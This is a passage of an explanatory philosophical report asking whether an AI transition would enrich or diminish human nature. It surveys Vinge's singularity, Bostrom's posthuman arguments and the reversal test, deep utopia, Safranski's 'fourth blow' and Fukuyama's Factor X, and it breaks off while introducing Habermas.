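# Would an advanced AI transition enhance or diminish human nature, and can this be judged in advance?

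## What an AI transition is and what could be meant by human nature

An AI transition is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) comes to exceed human ability in most fields and society reorganises around it. This could enhance or diminish what matters about human beings, and it may be impossible to tell which in advance. Philosophers developed much of the vocabulary for these questions in debates about drugs, genetic modification and life extension, and some of it needs adapting to apply to AI.

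### The singularity

The word "singularity" entered the subject through a conversation with von Neumann that Ulam (1958) recalled in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial essay for his fellow mathematician. They had discussed the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not go on. Ulam was paraphrasing, and his sentence does not mention intelligent machines. Just before it, he reported von Neumann's fear that people might one day stop prizing abstract science: "The interests of humanity may change," von Neumann said, and quite different things might come to occupy the mind. The earliest record of the idea therefore appears beside the thought that people's standards might change along with their circumstances.

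In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that machines with greater than human intelligence would bring "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He reasoned by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads, thousands of times faster than natural selection. A mind greater than the human one would run such trials faster still, and could use them to design a better mind. Vinge took this last step from the statistician I. J. Good, who had pointed out in the 1960s that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could build a machine better than itself. Vinge said he would be surprised if this point came before 2005 or after 2030.

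Vinge distinguished a mind like ours that merely runs faster from one that differs in kind, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. He thought minds that differ in kind were the better guide to what would follow. Such minds might copy and merge parts of themselves, and a self might grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. He wrote that the new era would be too different to fit our ideas of good and evil, which assume separate, unchanging minds connected by limited channels such as speech.

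Vinge did not quite keep to that view. In the same paper he forecasts mass technological unemployment, sketches a best case and a worst case, suggests that some notions of ethics would still apply, and adds that knowledge, memory and thought need never be lost. Someone who believed that every model fails at the singularity could not justify that last claim. It is fairer to read Vinge as saying that most models fail, which leaves open which ones still hold.

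Later writers used the word "Singularity" so loosely that Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, looked for what the careful accounts share, and found superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. Only discontinuity threatens foresight directly. Eden compares it to the edge of a black hole, past which an outside observer sees nothing. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts the other two but rejects discontinuity. He expects minds beyond ours but sees no reason to rank their arrival above earlier steps in the growth of complexity. An AI transition could therefore be enormous without being a Singularity in Vinge's sense, which requires a change so fast and so deep that earlier models of the world stop applying.

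As of December 2026, about four years before Vinge's window closes, AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One was the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems. OpenAI released the AI proof, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described it in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). AI systems also write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their abilities remain uneven. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task.

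### Two routes of change

An AI transition could change people themselves, through brain implants, genetic change or uploading (copying a mind into a computer). Or it could leave their bodies and brains alone and change their surroundings, such as the work they do, the company they keep and the institutions that govern them.

Eden draws a similar distinction, between a singularity of artificial minds and one of enhanced humans, and remarks that writers are usually pessimistic about the first and optimistic about the second. His distinction concerns who becomes superintelligent, while the two routes also concern what happens to everyone else. One event could lead to both routes, since an artificial mind that never merged with anyone might still design implants that people later chose to use.

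For now the routes are advancing at very different speeds. Building on the human mind has not proved easier than building a new one, although Vinge hoped it would. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a screen already delivers information to the brain about as well as the brain can take it in. To do better, an implant would have to connect with a person's existing thoughts, beliefs and skills, and present devices are nowhere near that. Meanwhile, more than a billion people use AI without any enhancement to their brains.

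The philosophical literature on enhancement is overwhelmingly about altered bodies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) notes that in these debates "enhancement" standardly means a biomedical intervention that takes people beyond what health requires, even though tools, training and social practices raise moral concerns of their own. The philosopher Allen Buchanan defines enhancement much more broadly, as "a human action of any kind" that improves a capacity normal people have or gives them a new one. His definition includes literacy and farming.

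In *The Subject of Enhancement*, Meacham (2015) takes the wide definition further than Buchanan does. He argues that an enhancement need not be deliberate, since writing probably did not begin as a plan to improve memory. Once a society has absorbed an enhancement, people stop seeing it as one. For example, where nearly everyone reads, reading is normal and illiteracy is an impairment. He then argues that language is itself such a technology, and that it produced much of what we call subjectivity. He adds that if technique helped to make the human subject, technique might also remove it. Even without accepting all of this, one can accept the more modest point that changed circumstances can alter a person as deeply as surgery can.

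### Human nature as description and as value

"Human nature" is harder to pin down than "singularity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* separates five traditional uses of the phrase:

- whatever remains of people after one subtracts culture and deliberate action;
- the inner blueprint that makes an infant develop as it does;
- the mature form towards which the infant develops;
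- that same form taken as a standard which people ought to meet;
- the features that make an organism a member of the species.

Evolutionary biology challenges much of this inheritance. A species is the product of a history, and critics such as the biologist Ernst Mayr held that evolution leaves no room for a fixed inner essence shared by all its members. People still expect facts about human nature to settle moral and political arguments, so it matters which sense of the term they use. If human nature is what remains after culture is subtracted, for example, then by definition new kinds of work and new institutions cannot change it, and most of what AI is now doing to people is excluded from the question without being examined.

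This report uses "human nature" in two senses. The descriptive sense covers the capacities, motives and limits that people typically have. The evaluative sense is narrower and covers only the human features that people think a good human life depends on. Neither sense determines who has rights, since a being could fall outside the species *Homo sapiens* and still belong to the moral community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on enhancement attributes many apparent disagreements in the field to confusing membership in the species with membership in the moral community.

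The descriptive list includes many traits that nobody would put on the evaluative one. People are prone to violence, for example, and they crave fat, salt and sugar. That craving kept their ancestors alive when food was scarce, but it now makes them ill, as Swan (2011) remarks in a review of Buchanan's *Better Than Human*. Weakening either trait would alter human nature in the descriptive sense without diminishing it in the evaluative sense. *Human nature and enhancement* (Buchanan, 2008) argues that because human nature contains bad characteristics as well as good ones, altering or even destroying it is not wrong in itself.

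Buchanan also answers the worry that, if what is good for us depends on our nature, changing that nature would remove the standard for judging the change. He replies that people already find fault with human nature, so their conception of the good must not be simply a copy of it. This is right as far as it goes, but the standard might still come from some particular part of human nature, such as sympathy or the fear of death, and changing that part would then put the standard at risk. Blackford (2021), who is friendly to the argument, notes in *Destiny and Desire* that Buchanan does not say where the standard comes from or whether it has any objective authority.

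The argument also requires that removing the bad traits not put the good ones at too much risk. Critics of enhancement doubt that the traits can be separated so neatly, and some of them hold that ageing, suffering and dying, which look like defects, are central to what makes a human life valuable. Buchanan sees no reason to expect such damage from well-chosen interventions. An AI transition is a harder case for him, because when it changes people by changing their circumstances, nobody selects the traits one at a time.

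The two senses can also differ in the other direction. A translator might keep all her abilities but no longer be needed by anyone. If a good life depends partly on being useful to others, she has lost something that a survey of human abilities before and after the transition would not show.

### Enhancement, moderate and radical

"Enhance" has a similar double meaning. Buchanan defines an enhancement as an improvement to a particular capacity, which does not necessarily make the person's life better. Meacham's reason for this narrow definition is that if "enhancement" meant whatever raises well-being, asking whether enhancement is good for people would be asking whether what is good for them is good for them.

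Enhancing a human capacity may not improve a person's life. A better long-term memory might make someone miserable, and extra years of life might be years of frailty. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller, whose book is discussed in *Better Humans?* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), suggests that greater compassion could make a person less cheerful because they would notice more suffering. Anomaly (2012), in a review of Buchanan's *Beyond Humanity?*, reports Buchanan's comparison of enhancement to literacy and science, which can leave people better or worse off depending on how they use them.

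According to an article in The Philosopher, Julian Savulescu and Guy Kahane use a broader definition, under which an enhancement is any change in a person's biology or psychology that makes that person better off. Meacham himself wavers, since he wants enhancements to aim at capacities but denies that the miserable man's memory has been improved in any sense that matters. The narrow definition is more useful for thinking about an AI transition because it lets someone grant that people with AI will calculate, diagnose and write better than people without it, and still ask whether they will live better.

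How far an improvement goes matters as well as what it improves. The philosopher Nicholas Agar calls an enhancement moderate if it brings an ability to a level within or close to what is now possible for human beings, and radical if it goes far beyond that. His markers of what is now possible, as Blackford reports them, are Usain Bolt's sprinting, Albert Einstein's intellect and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997. A drug that helped somebody run 100 metres in 9.2 seconds would fall in the grey area between moderate and radical, while a device that let a person keep up with a cheetah would clearly be radical. Agar welcomes moderate enhancement and opposes the radical kind.

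Radical enhancement leads to the posthuman, a word with several meanings. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning a general central capacity that greatly exceeds the most any present human could attain without new technology. He lists three such capacities: healthspan (the ability to stay healthy, active and productive), cognition, and emotion, which covers both enjoying life and responding fittingly to events and other people. A woman who stayed vigorous for 300 years would count as posthuman even with an ordinary mind and ordinary moods.

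Bostrom's definition is based on capacities, not ancestry. The philosopher David Roden has in mind something stranger, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) summarises as technological successors of the human race that might cease to be human altogether. His test for them is disconnection, which occurs when something that human society made can function and reproduce outside it. From here on, "posthuman" has this broader sense and refers to any descendant of humans, biological or artificial, that has ceased to be human through technical change, though this might not include Bostrom's long-lived woman.

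### Whether the change is good and whether anyone can know

Bostrom claims that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be very good for most people now alive. He does not claim that all posthuman lives would be good, and he sets aside cost, risk and social consequences. Because his thesis is only about what is possible, someone could accept it without knowing whether an actual AI transition would lead to one of the good possibilities or one of the wretched ones. He also admits that our ability to imagine such lives "trails off" as they become less like our own.

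Whether an AI transition would be good and whether anyone can know this beforehand are separate questions, though people often use an argument about one to answer the other, largely without noticing. *Evaluating the Posthuman Future* (Holm, 2016) concludes that assessing whether a posthuman future is desirable is "close to impossible". This conclusion is about what we can know, and it does not support the view that such a future would be bad. Similarly, Bostrom's hopeful thesis does not support the view that people can foresee that future.

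Both questions also depend on whose values are used to judge. Blackford considers three candidates: the values people hold now, the values they expect to hold after the change, and some set of values with authority over both. These values could easily conflict. If hardly anyone did difficult work after the transition, and hardly anyone minded, people now might call that a loss, while people living then might find the complaint quaint.

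People who live after a change may sometimes be better placed to judge it than those who live before it. The philosopher Jonathan Glover suggested in 1984 that human beings could reach a limit in their capacity to understand the universe, and that their descendants might be thankful if someone had decided in advance to raise it. Those descendants would know what lay past the limit, unlike the people who made the decision, but they would be judging the decision with minds it had shaped.

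A standard independent of both groups, if there is one, would settle such disputes. Blackford doubts that people can judge by anything except their present desires and values, though he adds that those values include some willingness to change. Even if an independent standard exists, someone would have to apply it, and that person would be living either before the transition or after it.

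## Philosophical arguments that the transition would enrich human nature

Philosophers and futurists have offered at least six reasons to expect an AI transition to enrich human nature. Four come from the debate over enhancement and concern altered bodies and minds: people naturally strive to exceed their limits, evolution left them with many flaws, nobody can explain why their present abilities should be the best possible, and the greatest goods may lie beyond anything they can now experience. The other two could hold even if nobody's brain changed. Machines might free people from having to be useful, and people might learn what is really special about being human once machines surpass them at thinking.

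### Striving past limits

The simplest argument is that striving past limits is part of human nature, and a change that expresses human nature continues it. People who used AI to outgrow their present limits would therefore remain fully human, and perhaps become more so. Julian Savulescu and the inventor Ray Kurzweil have both argued along these lines. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil forecasts human-level AI by 2029 and a Singularity by 2045, with human minds merging with machines. In *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, Sarosiek (2025) objects that Kurzweil presents this future as destiny, and doubts that acceleration alone amounts to a direction.

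Bostrom shares much of Kurzweil's hope but rejects his argument. He is not sure that people naturally strive past limits, since they resisted many great inventions and often persecuted the inventors. Technology may have advanced in spite of human nature, because inventions were useful and gave their users an edge over competitors. Even if striving is part of human nature, he says, that gives no reason at all to think it good, because human nature contains so much that is bad. Striving may belong to human nature in the descriptive sense, but including it in the evaluative sense requires a separate argument.

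Blackford makes a more modest argument in reply to critics who see hatred behind the wish to change people. Peter Berkowitz read Nietzsche's ambition to surpass the human as a confession of hatred for the human condition, and Michael Hauskeller suspects something similar of transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology. Blackford replies that people can be dissatisfied with something without hating it. For example, LeRoy Walters and Julie Gage Palmer wrote in a book on gene therapy that they were dissatisfied with violent aggression, but they hoped only to moderate it. Blackford adds that our standards may well come from our nature without forbidding us to change it, and that evolution may even have produced a species "whose nature is to seek to change itself".

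This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that wanting to change betrays humanity, but it does not show that the change would enrich anybody. It also faces a difficulty specific to AI, because if machines pass the limits while people watch, no one has striven to pass them, and the people who care most about striving lose the most. The argument fits brain implants much better than a transition that mainly changes people's surroundings.

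Ted Chu's *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* (2014) argues that humanity's purpose is to create autonomous, non-biological "cosmic beings" that will carry evolution forward, and that peace, prosperity and happiness matter only as far as they serve that purpose. Blackford, who examines the book at length, cannot find a source for such a duty, since no law or moral system contains it, few people want it, and Chu does not believe in a personal God who could command it. A simpler problem is that human beings would not be part of the result, so it could not enrich human nature, however splendid the cosmic beings were.

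### Flawed design and ageing

Buchanan argues that the present human form does not reflect nature's wisdom and that people may improve on it. Natural selection is blind, builds new designs on top of old ones, and favours whatever gets genes into the next generation, whether or not it makes for a good life. As a result, Buchanan writes in a line that Blackford quotes, "evolution inevitably produces suboptimal designs".

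Ageing is Blackford's best example. Animals past their reproductive years contribute little to the gene pool, so genes that harm their carriers only late in life escape selection, and the body declines. According to Blackford, most scientific accounts treat ageing as a side effect of this history that serves no purpose. He reckons that people function near their peak only from their late teens to their late thirties, and he compares the decline that follows to death, because it stops people doing what they used to do and enjoy.

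Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, give four reasons why evolution would not have set human abilities at the best level:

- Surroundings have changed, so that abstract reasoning matters far more now than it did on the savanna.
- Old trade-offs have lapsed. Larger brains used to cost scarce food and make birth more dangerous, but rich societies have plenty of food and can perform caesareans.
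- Some useful traits need several mutations at once, and the right combination may never have turned up.
- What spreads genes can be terrible for people, as a capacity for plunder and cruelty might be.

They also give an example where the reasoning does not apply. The heart does the same job now as it did in the Pleistocene, and evolution had ample time to adjust its size, so its size relative to the body is probably about right.

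All this makes it very likely that better human designs are possible, but people may not be able to find and build them. Sarosiek points out that ageing involves interactions between genes, the environment and the body's own regulation, and she expects reversing it to be much harder than Kurzweil assumes. She also thinks that awareness of death gives experience its value. That is a serious objection to Kurzweil's promise of immortality but a weak one to longer youth, since people who did not age could still die in accidents and, as Bostrom notes, could still choose when to stop living.

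Buchanan's argument assumes that people suffer because evolution fitted them to surroundings that no longer exist. The craving for sugar is one example. If that is right, an AI transition that changes their surroundings faster and further than before should make the fit worse. The argument therefore favours the transition only if people can redesign themselves about as fast as AI changes their surroundings.

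### The reversal test

Many people who accept that human abilities are not ideal still think changing them would make things worse. Bostrom and Ord suspect that some of these people simply favour whatever already exists, a mistake psychologists call status quo bias. One of the studies they cite asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers who already had reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In that second group, 58.3% preferred to keep their less reliable service, and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

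The reversal test is a way to detect status quo bias. Someone who thinks that raising a trait would have bad consequences overall, and that lowering it would too, has to explain why the trait can't be improved by changing it in either direction. If they have no explanation, that is a reason to suspect bias.

Let *V*(*x*) be how good the consequences are when the trait has level *x*. Anyone who rejects a small change in either direction is claiming that today's level is a local maximum of *V*, meaning that a slightly higher or lower level would have worse consequences. Most curves have few local maxima compared with their other points, so it would be quite a coincidence if today's level were one.

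Bostrom and Ord apply this to lifespan. The President's Council on Bioethics, an American advisory body, worried in its report *Beyond Therapy* that life might be worth less without an end in sight. It then asked whether people had already extended life too far, but said that it neither favoured shortening lives nor considered the present lifespan ideal. If the present length is not ideal, however, some other length would be better. Bostrom and Ord complain that the council dropped the subject at the point where it needed to give an argument.

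The council could have answered that changing the lifespan would be too costly or too risky. Bostrom and Ord devised a double reversal test to deal with such replies. Suppose something in the environment is about to shorten healthy life, and a treatment that slows ageing would exactly cancel the effect. Most people would take the treatment. Years later the hazard is about to disappear, and because the treatment still works, people will now live longer than before. Hardly anyone would say that people should take up heavy smoking to keep their lifespan where it was, although the outcome is the same as if they had extended life without any hazard. Their answer already takes into account any fears about costs and risks, so it is harder to raise those fears again as a separate objection.

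The reversal test gives a different result for memory. Bostrom admits elsewhere that it is not obvious how much forgetting is desirable. A person who forgot less would keep more useful facts, but would also keep old grievances fresh and have more to sort through. Someone who thinks that both more and less forgetting would be worse can therefore explain why, which is all the test requires. Bostrom and Ord say much the same about making everybody four inches taller. Clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people's present heights, and there is no obvious benefit that would justify changing them.

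The test is weakest for large changes, and an AI transition would be a very large one. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for a big jump, because a wide interval is more likely than a narrow one to contain a peak. They reply in another footnote by imagining a series of poisonings, each followed by a treatment and a recovery, until average intelligence is far above today's, and they ask at which point anyone should have refused. But a series of steps can lead to a bad outcome even when no single step looks worth refusing, and the people judging the later steps would not be the same people who judged the first.

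The reversal test also needs one measurable trait that can go up or down. An AI transition would change work, friendship, government and knowledge together, and this combination of changes has no opposite. Where there is something like an opposite, some critics will choose it. Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to what they did not choose. Bostrom and Ord allow that he may pass their test, since he seems to want parents to have less control than they have now. Someone who wants less AI than there is today passes for the same reason.

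Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test applies to fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord suppose, and that they overlooked a way to meet its burden of proof. G. A. Cohen's view that existing valuable things deserve keeping even when something better could replace them would also give a critic a principled reason to refuse change in both directions. The test detects only a bias towards what exists, not the opposite bias towards novelty, which Bostrom and Ord expect their opponents to allege. It is powerful against people who oppose a slightly longer life or a slightly better mind and cannot say why, but it gives very little reason to expect good things of an AI transition as a whole.

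### Goods beyond present reach

Bostrom has an argument that is built for large changes. It relies on what philosophers call a dispositional theory of value, and it can be set out in three steps:

1. Something is valuable for a person if that person would value it when perfectly rational, perfectly informed and perfectly acquainted with it.
2. There may be experiences and abilities that no present human being can be acquainted with, but that people would value if they were.
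3. So such things may be valuable for people already, by the values they now have.

In *Transhumanist Values* and *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom argues that the values people hold before the transition already favour the goods that would come after it. If the argument works, nobody has to choose between those values and the ones people would hold afterwards. Bostrom compares present human beings to children, who cannot understand why adults make so much fuss about romantic love.

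The second step is the one that needs evidence, and Bostrom looks for it among the people best placed to judge. Healthy 90-year-olds mostly want another year of life, and they know more about being 90 than they did at 20. He cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, in which 40.8% would not give up any time alive in exchange for better health. People guess badly about such things before they experience them. In one survey, only 27% said they would like to live to 100 or more, yet 64% of the same respondents said that reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking, alcohol or stress. Bostrom's impression is that gifted people are the keenest to improve their mental abilities further, and that a fine musician, for example, practises harder than someone with no ear for music. He infers that greater ability would probably remain rewarding beyond the present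 human maximum.

He admits that some of this evidence is weak. The claim about gifted people rests on anecdote and his own observation, and he notes that they may have become gifted because they already wanted it more. The very old may cling to life out of an irrational fear of death. Contentment can also come from getting used to one's situation, which would make it an adaptive preference and poor evidence that the situation is good. Above all, his evidence comes only from people within the human range, such as musicians who found it worthwhile to go from good to excellent, and nobody can report on going beyond the best that humans have managed.

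Bostrom also argues from a story about a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and the sea, and suggests that so much land must contain something of great value. The range of possible posthuman lives is similarly far larger than the range of human ones, so there is little reason to suppose that the human range contains all the best lives. This is a persuasive argument that some of the best possible lives are posthuman. But the larger range also contains more bad lives, and its size doesn't indicate which kind people would reach first. An AI transition would lead to one particular part of that range, perhaps not one that people had chosen.

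In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Vaccari (2019), one of Bostrom's critics, disputes the claim that posthumanity will be a better state than present humanity, which he calls the Posthuman Beneficence Argument. Bostrom's paper defends only the claim that it could be better, and this difference matters in judging the criticism.

In another story by Bostrom and Ord, a tribe of *Australopithecus*, a genus of early human relatives, debates whether to raise its intelligence to the modern human level. The members could not have foreseen literature, music or humour, which modern people are glad to have. But no *Australopithecus* ever enjoyed them, so the existence of better lives does not show that anyone became better off.

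Bostrom thinks a human being could become posthuman and remain the same person, much as a child does when growing up. He lists the conditions that would make the case for this strongest, though he does not think all of them must hold. The change should be gradual and add abilities without removing old ones. The person should choose each step freely and competently, keep old memories and many basic desires and relationships, still be able to use the old abilities from time to time, and be able to fit the change into their life story. A course of treatments might meet all these conditions, but a fast AI transition would probably fail at least two, since it would not be gradual and most people would not have chosen it step by step.

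### Life without necessary work

People spend much of their lives on tasks that someone has to do. Superintelligent machines could do those tasks instead. People could then spend their time on whatever is good in itself, which would make their lives richer. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) grants the first two claims for the sake of argument, assumes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well, and asks whether the conclusion follows. He calls the result a "post-instrumental" condition, in which human effort is not needed for any practical purpose, and adds that human nature would become fully malleable.

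Hammerton (2024), in a review of *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom calls the end of paid work "shallow redundancy" and thinks a culture of leisure could handle it by teaching people to enjoy art, sport, nature, games, food, conversation and the spiritual life. "Deep redundancy" is the larger problem, because even self-improvement would take no effort. People at leisure today still have to exercise to get fit and study to learn Greek, but in deep utopia tiny robots could condition the body overnight and AI could write new knowledge straight into the brain. This raises the question of what point there would be in doing anything.

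Bostrom argues that lives in deep utopia could contain enormous pleasure and intense experiences of beauty, and that enhanced minds could appreciate far more than present ones can. AI could also set people tasks that stretch them, which he calls "artificial purpose". The Independent gives the example of climbing Everest, which nobody needs to do but people still find meaningful. The newspaper also describes what Bostrom calls "sociocultural entanglement", as when someone makes a gift by hand for a person they love.

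The gift is the best of these answers to the worry that machines would make human effort redundant. A machine could knit a better scarf, but if the recipient wants one made by a particular friend, the friend's effort is not redundant. Climbing Everest would stay worthwhile for a similar reason, since climbers do not mind that aircraft go higher. But both examples cover only things people do as gifts or for the challenge. They do not replace the satisfaction of a nurse or a plumber whose patients and customers would be worse off without them. Most people in deep utopia would lack that satisfaction, like the translator who kept all her abilities after everyone had stopped needing them.

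Philosophers disagree about how much people would lose in what Nick Bostrom calls a deep utopia, where technology has made human effort unnecessary for practical purposes. According to Thaddeus Metz, a leading writer on meaning in life, a meaningful life has to be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. Bostrom accepts that people in deep utopia would not meet this standard, but he asks why it would not be enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good. Deep utopia would offer better opportunities for that than the present world does. He also sketches a theory of meaning on which it could be enough.

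Hammerton finds the discussion stimulating but says that Bostrom never explains how to weigh different sources of value in a life against each other. The complaint is fair and central to the argument. Most people agree that deep utopia would bring gains in pleasure and appreciation and a loss in usefulness, so whether it would enrich human nature depends on how much the gains matter compared with the loss.

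The reviewer at Bayesian Investor, in *Deep Utopia* (2024), suspects that the problem of purpose is partly cultural. Bostrom is writing about people much like himself, in rich Western societies, and some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. Someone who lived for millions of years would presumably also come to feel differently about it. If so, the loss may be smaller than it seems to us now. But any estimate of the gains would then be equally parochial, because the same people, with the same tastes, are imagining how much they would enjoy a life of constant beauty.

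### A fourth blow to human pride

An AI transition might also improve people by correcting their idea of themselves. In a 1917 essay, Sigmund Freud wrote that science had dealt human vanity three blows. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that people share ancestors with apes, and Freud believed he had shown that the unconscious guides the mind. The German philosopher Rüdiger Safranski adds a fourth in his book *Die vierte Kränkung* (roughly, "the fourth blow"). He argues that machines will surpass people in intelligence, so intelligence can no longer be what makes people special.

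Safranski is optimistic. As a Bloomberg columnist summarises his reasoning in Mint, the first three blows did not debase humanity as people had feared, and "arguably elevated us". He argues that the fourth, from AI, can do the same by showing that we were wrong to base human dignity on intelligence rather than on *Geist*, or spirit, the inner life of a being that suffers, hopes and fears. In Krone's *Safranski erklärt, warum KI den Menschen kränkt*, an article on an interview with him, Safranski distinguishes living spirit, which sits in a body and always thinks in some mood, from the dead spirit of chess and mathematics, where he expects people will soon stand no chance against AI. He thinks the wound comes from noticing how mechanical parts of our mental life are, including much of what we say, but that noticing this is also an opportunity to think more carefully about what being human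 means.

Arianna Huffington, the founder of *The Huffington Post*, reaches a similar conclusion on more religious grounds. In *AI's Greatest Gift To Humanity*, she calls defining people by their intelligence a "massive category error" and hopes that being surpassed by AI will turn them towards wisdom, generosity and the search for something transcendent.

The columnist's main objection is that Safranski assumes AI can never become conscious, although scientists are only beginning to understand consciousness. If he were wrong, spirit would no longer distinguish people from machines, just as intelligence no longer does, and people would have to look for a third thing that machines lacked. That makes it risky to base human dignity on what machines cannot do. It is also odd to do so, because kindness would be no less valuable in a person if a machine could be kind too.

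Even if Safranski is right about consciousness, human nature might not improve. Copernicus gave people a truer description of their place in the universe, which added to their knowledge but did not make them cleverer or kinder. To conclude that a better description of ourselves would make us better people, Safranski needs the further premise that people grow to fit the way they see themselves.

He may well believe something like it. He told Krone that the human being is a "Halbfabrikat", a half-finished product that needs culture to complete it, and a creature like that could be partly made by its self-image. If people stopped ranking each other by cleverness, they might treat each other better, which would change how they live as well as what they think.

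But the premise that people come to resemble their self-image also means that AI could diminish them. According to Watson's *Wie wir die KI vermenschlichen und dabei uns selbst entwerten* (How we humanise AI and devalue ourselves in the process), Safranski himself warns that uncritical use of AI could devalue the very qualities that distinguish people from machines. People talk to the machine as though it were a person while increasingly adapting themselves to the way it works. If they do this for long enough, they come to resemble a mistaken self-image.

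The three earlier blows are poor evidence about whether AI will enrich or diminish human nature. Freud chose them, and included his own work among them. The people who judge that they elevated humanity grew up with the new picture and never held the old one. The earlier blows also changed only what people believed, while AI also changes what they practise every day, such as writing letters and doing accounts. Huffington worries about this too. She describes studies of people who lose skills by handing tasks to AI, and of users who accept its answers over their own judgement even when it is wrong. The good outcome she hopes for depends on school curricula, rituals, new norms and products designed to send people back to their own lives. A society could adopt most of these without any AI transition, and could also fail to adopt them during one.

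## Philosophical arguments that the transition would diminish human nature

Those who expect an AI transition to diminish human nature disagree about what people would lose. Some say people would lose equal standing or the freedom to direct their own lives. Others say they would lose the things that only human beings value, the limits that structure a human life, valuable things that already exist, or control over their own institutions.

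Only some of these arguments depend on a theory of human nature. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama needs one because he derives equal rights from an essence that all people share. Agar needs one because he thinks some things are valuable only for members of our species. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas needs only a claim about what people must believe about their origins to feel free. G. A. Cohen's defence of existing things and the argument that people will slowly lose control of society require no such theory. Fukuyama therefore has to answer Buchanan's point that human nature mixes good and bad, but Cohen does not.

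### Factor X and equal standing

In *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama (2002) reads Thomas Jefferson's statement that all men are created equal as a claim about what human beings are like. In 1776 women and African Americans had no political rights, because people believed they lacked the necessary intelligence or character. Fukuyama argues that rights spread as people learned that these beliefs were false and that humans are fairly similar beneath their outward differences. Equal rights therefore depend on this similarity, which technology could remove. If rich parents could buy genetic improvements, their children would inherit a biological advantage as well as a social one, and some people might really be born fitter to rule than others.

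Fukuyama calls the shared human essence "Factor X". The podcaster Joseph Walker explains in *Notes on ‘Our Posthuman Future’, by Francis Fukuyama* that it is the whole formed by qualities such as reason, language, moral choice and consciousness, not any one of them, and that every human being has the genes to grow into it. Human nature also includes cruelty, so Fukuyama relies on rational discussion of human ends to decide which parts of it support rights. He rates the range of human emotions at least as highly as reason. In 2002 he therefore accepted that machines might come close to human intelligence but did not think this endangered human dignity, because he saw no way for a machine to acquire fear, hope or desire. Safranski later relied on much the same assumption.

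In *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama also imagines an opponent of his view who says that people have no fixed characteristics except a general ability to choose what to be. The opponent asks why dignity should require anyone to keep emotional responses that evolution produced by accident.

Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, gives the fullest reply. He distinguishes dignity as moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, from dignity as excellence, which people have to very different degrees. A posthuman could have dignity in either sense. Bostrom thinks Fukuyama treats moral recognition as a fixed quantity, which newcomers can gain only if others lose it. Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to non-white people, and the total has grown. Bostrom also argues that peace doesn't depend on equal abilities. The tallest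 90% of the population could in principle enslave the shortest 10%, but they don't, and laws and institutions exist to prevent it.

The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* criticizes him for taking the idea of dignity as excellence from the philosopher Aurel Kolnai while ignoring passages in which Kolnai warns against the kind of posthuman world Bostrom imagines. Bostrom's appeal to history has a more serious weakness. If Fukuyama is right, societies granted full moral status to more people because they discovered that the supposed differences between them were imaginary, whereas posthumans really would differ from humans. People with severe disabilities are better evidence for Bostrom's view, because they do differ in ability and still have full moral status.

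Even that evidence shows only that basic respect can survive a large gap in ability. Political power may not survive one. In the 2025 interview *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, Walker asked whether Neanderthals would have had rights. Fukuyama said people would want to protect them from suffering but might not let them vote, much as children do not vote now. He also pointed out that adults with severe Alzheimer's cannot drive or make independent decisions. If the gap between AI systems, or the people who command them, and everyone else became like the gap between adults and children, everyone else might still be protected from cruelty but lose their political power.

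Such a gap would not require genetic engineering. Fukuyama told Walker that medieval aristocrats were taller than the poor because they ate better, and that the difference in height reinforced the belief in separate political classes.

Fukuyama's predictions also test whether a theory of human nature can identify the dangerous technology in advance, and so far his theory has pointed to the wrong one. In 2002 he said that information technology did little social harm and needed no heavy regulation, while biotechnology was "a different kettle of fish". By 2025 only three gene-edited babies were known, and he conceded that the internet had been far more disruptive than he had imagined, because it had destroyed the shared facts that democracy relies on. He still expects biotechnology to matter more in the long run.

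### Authorship of one's own life

Habermas worries about a different kind of inequality, between people who design others and the people they design. Metapsychology's review of his book *The Future of Human Nature* summarises his argument that a child whose parents chose her abilities would grow up seeing herself as partly someone else's project, and would share the authorship of her life with them. Habermas contrasts this with upbringing, since a teenager can dispute and reject what her parents taught her but cannot reject the genes they chose.

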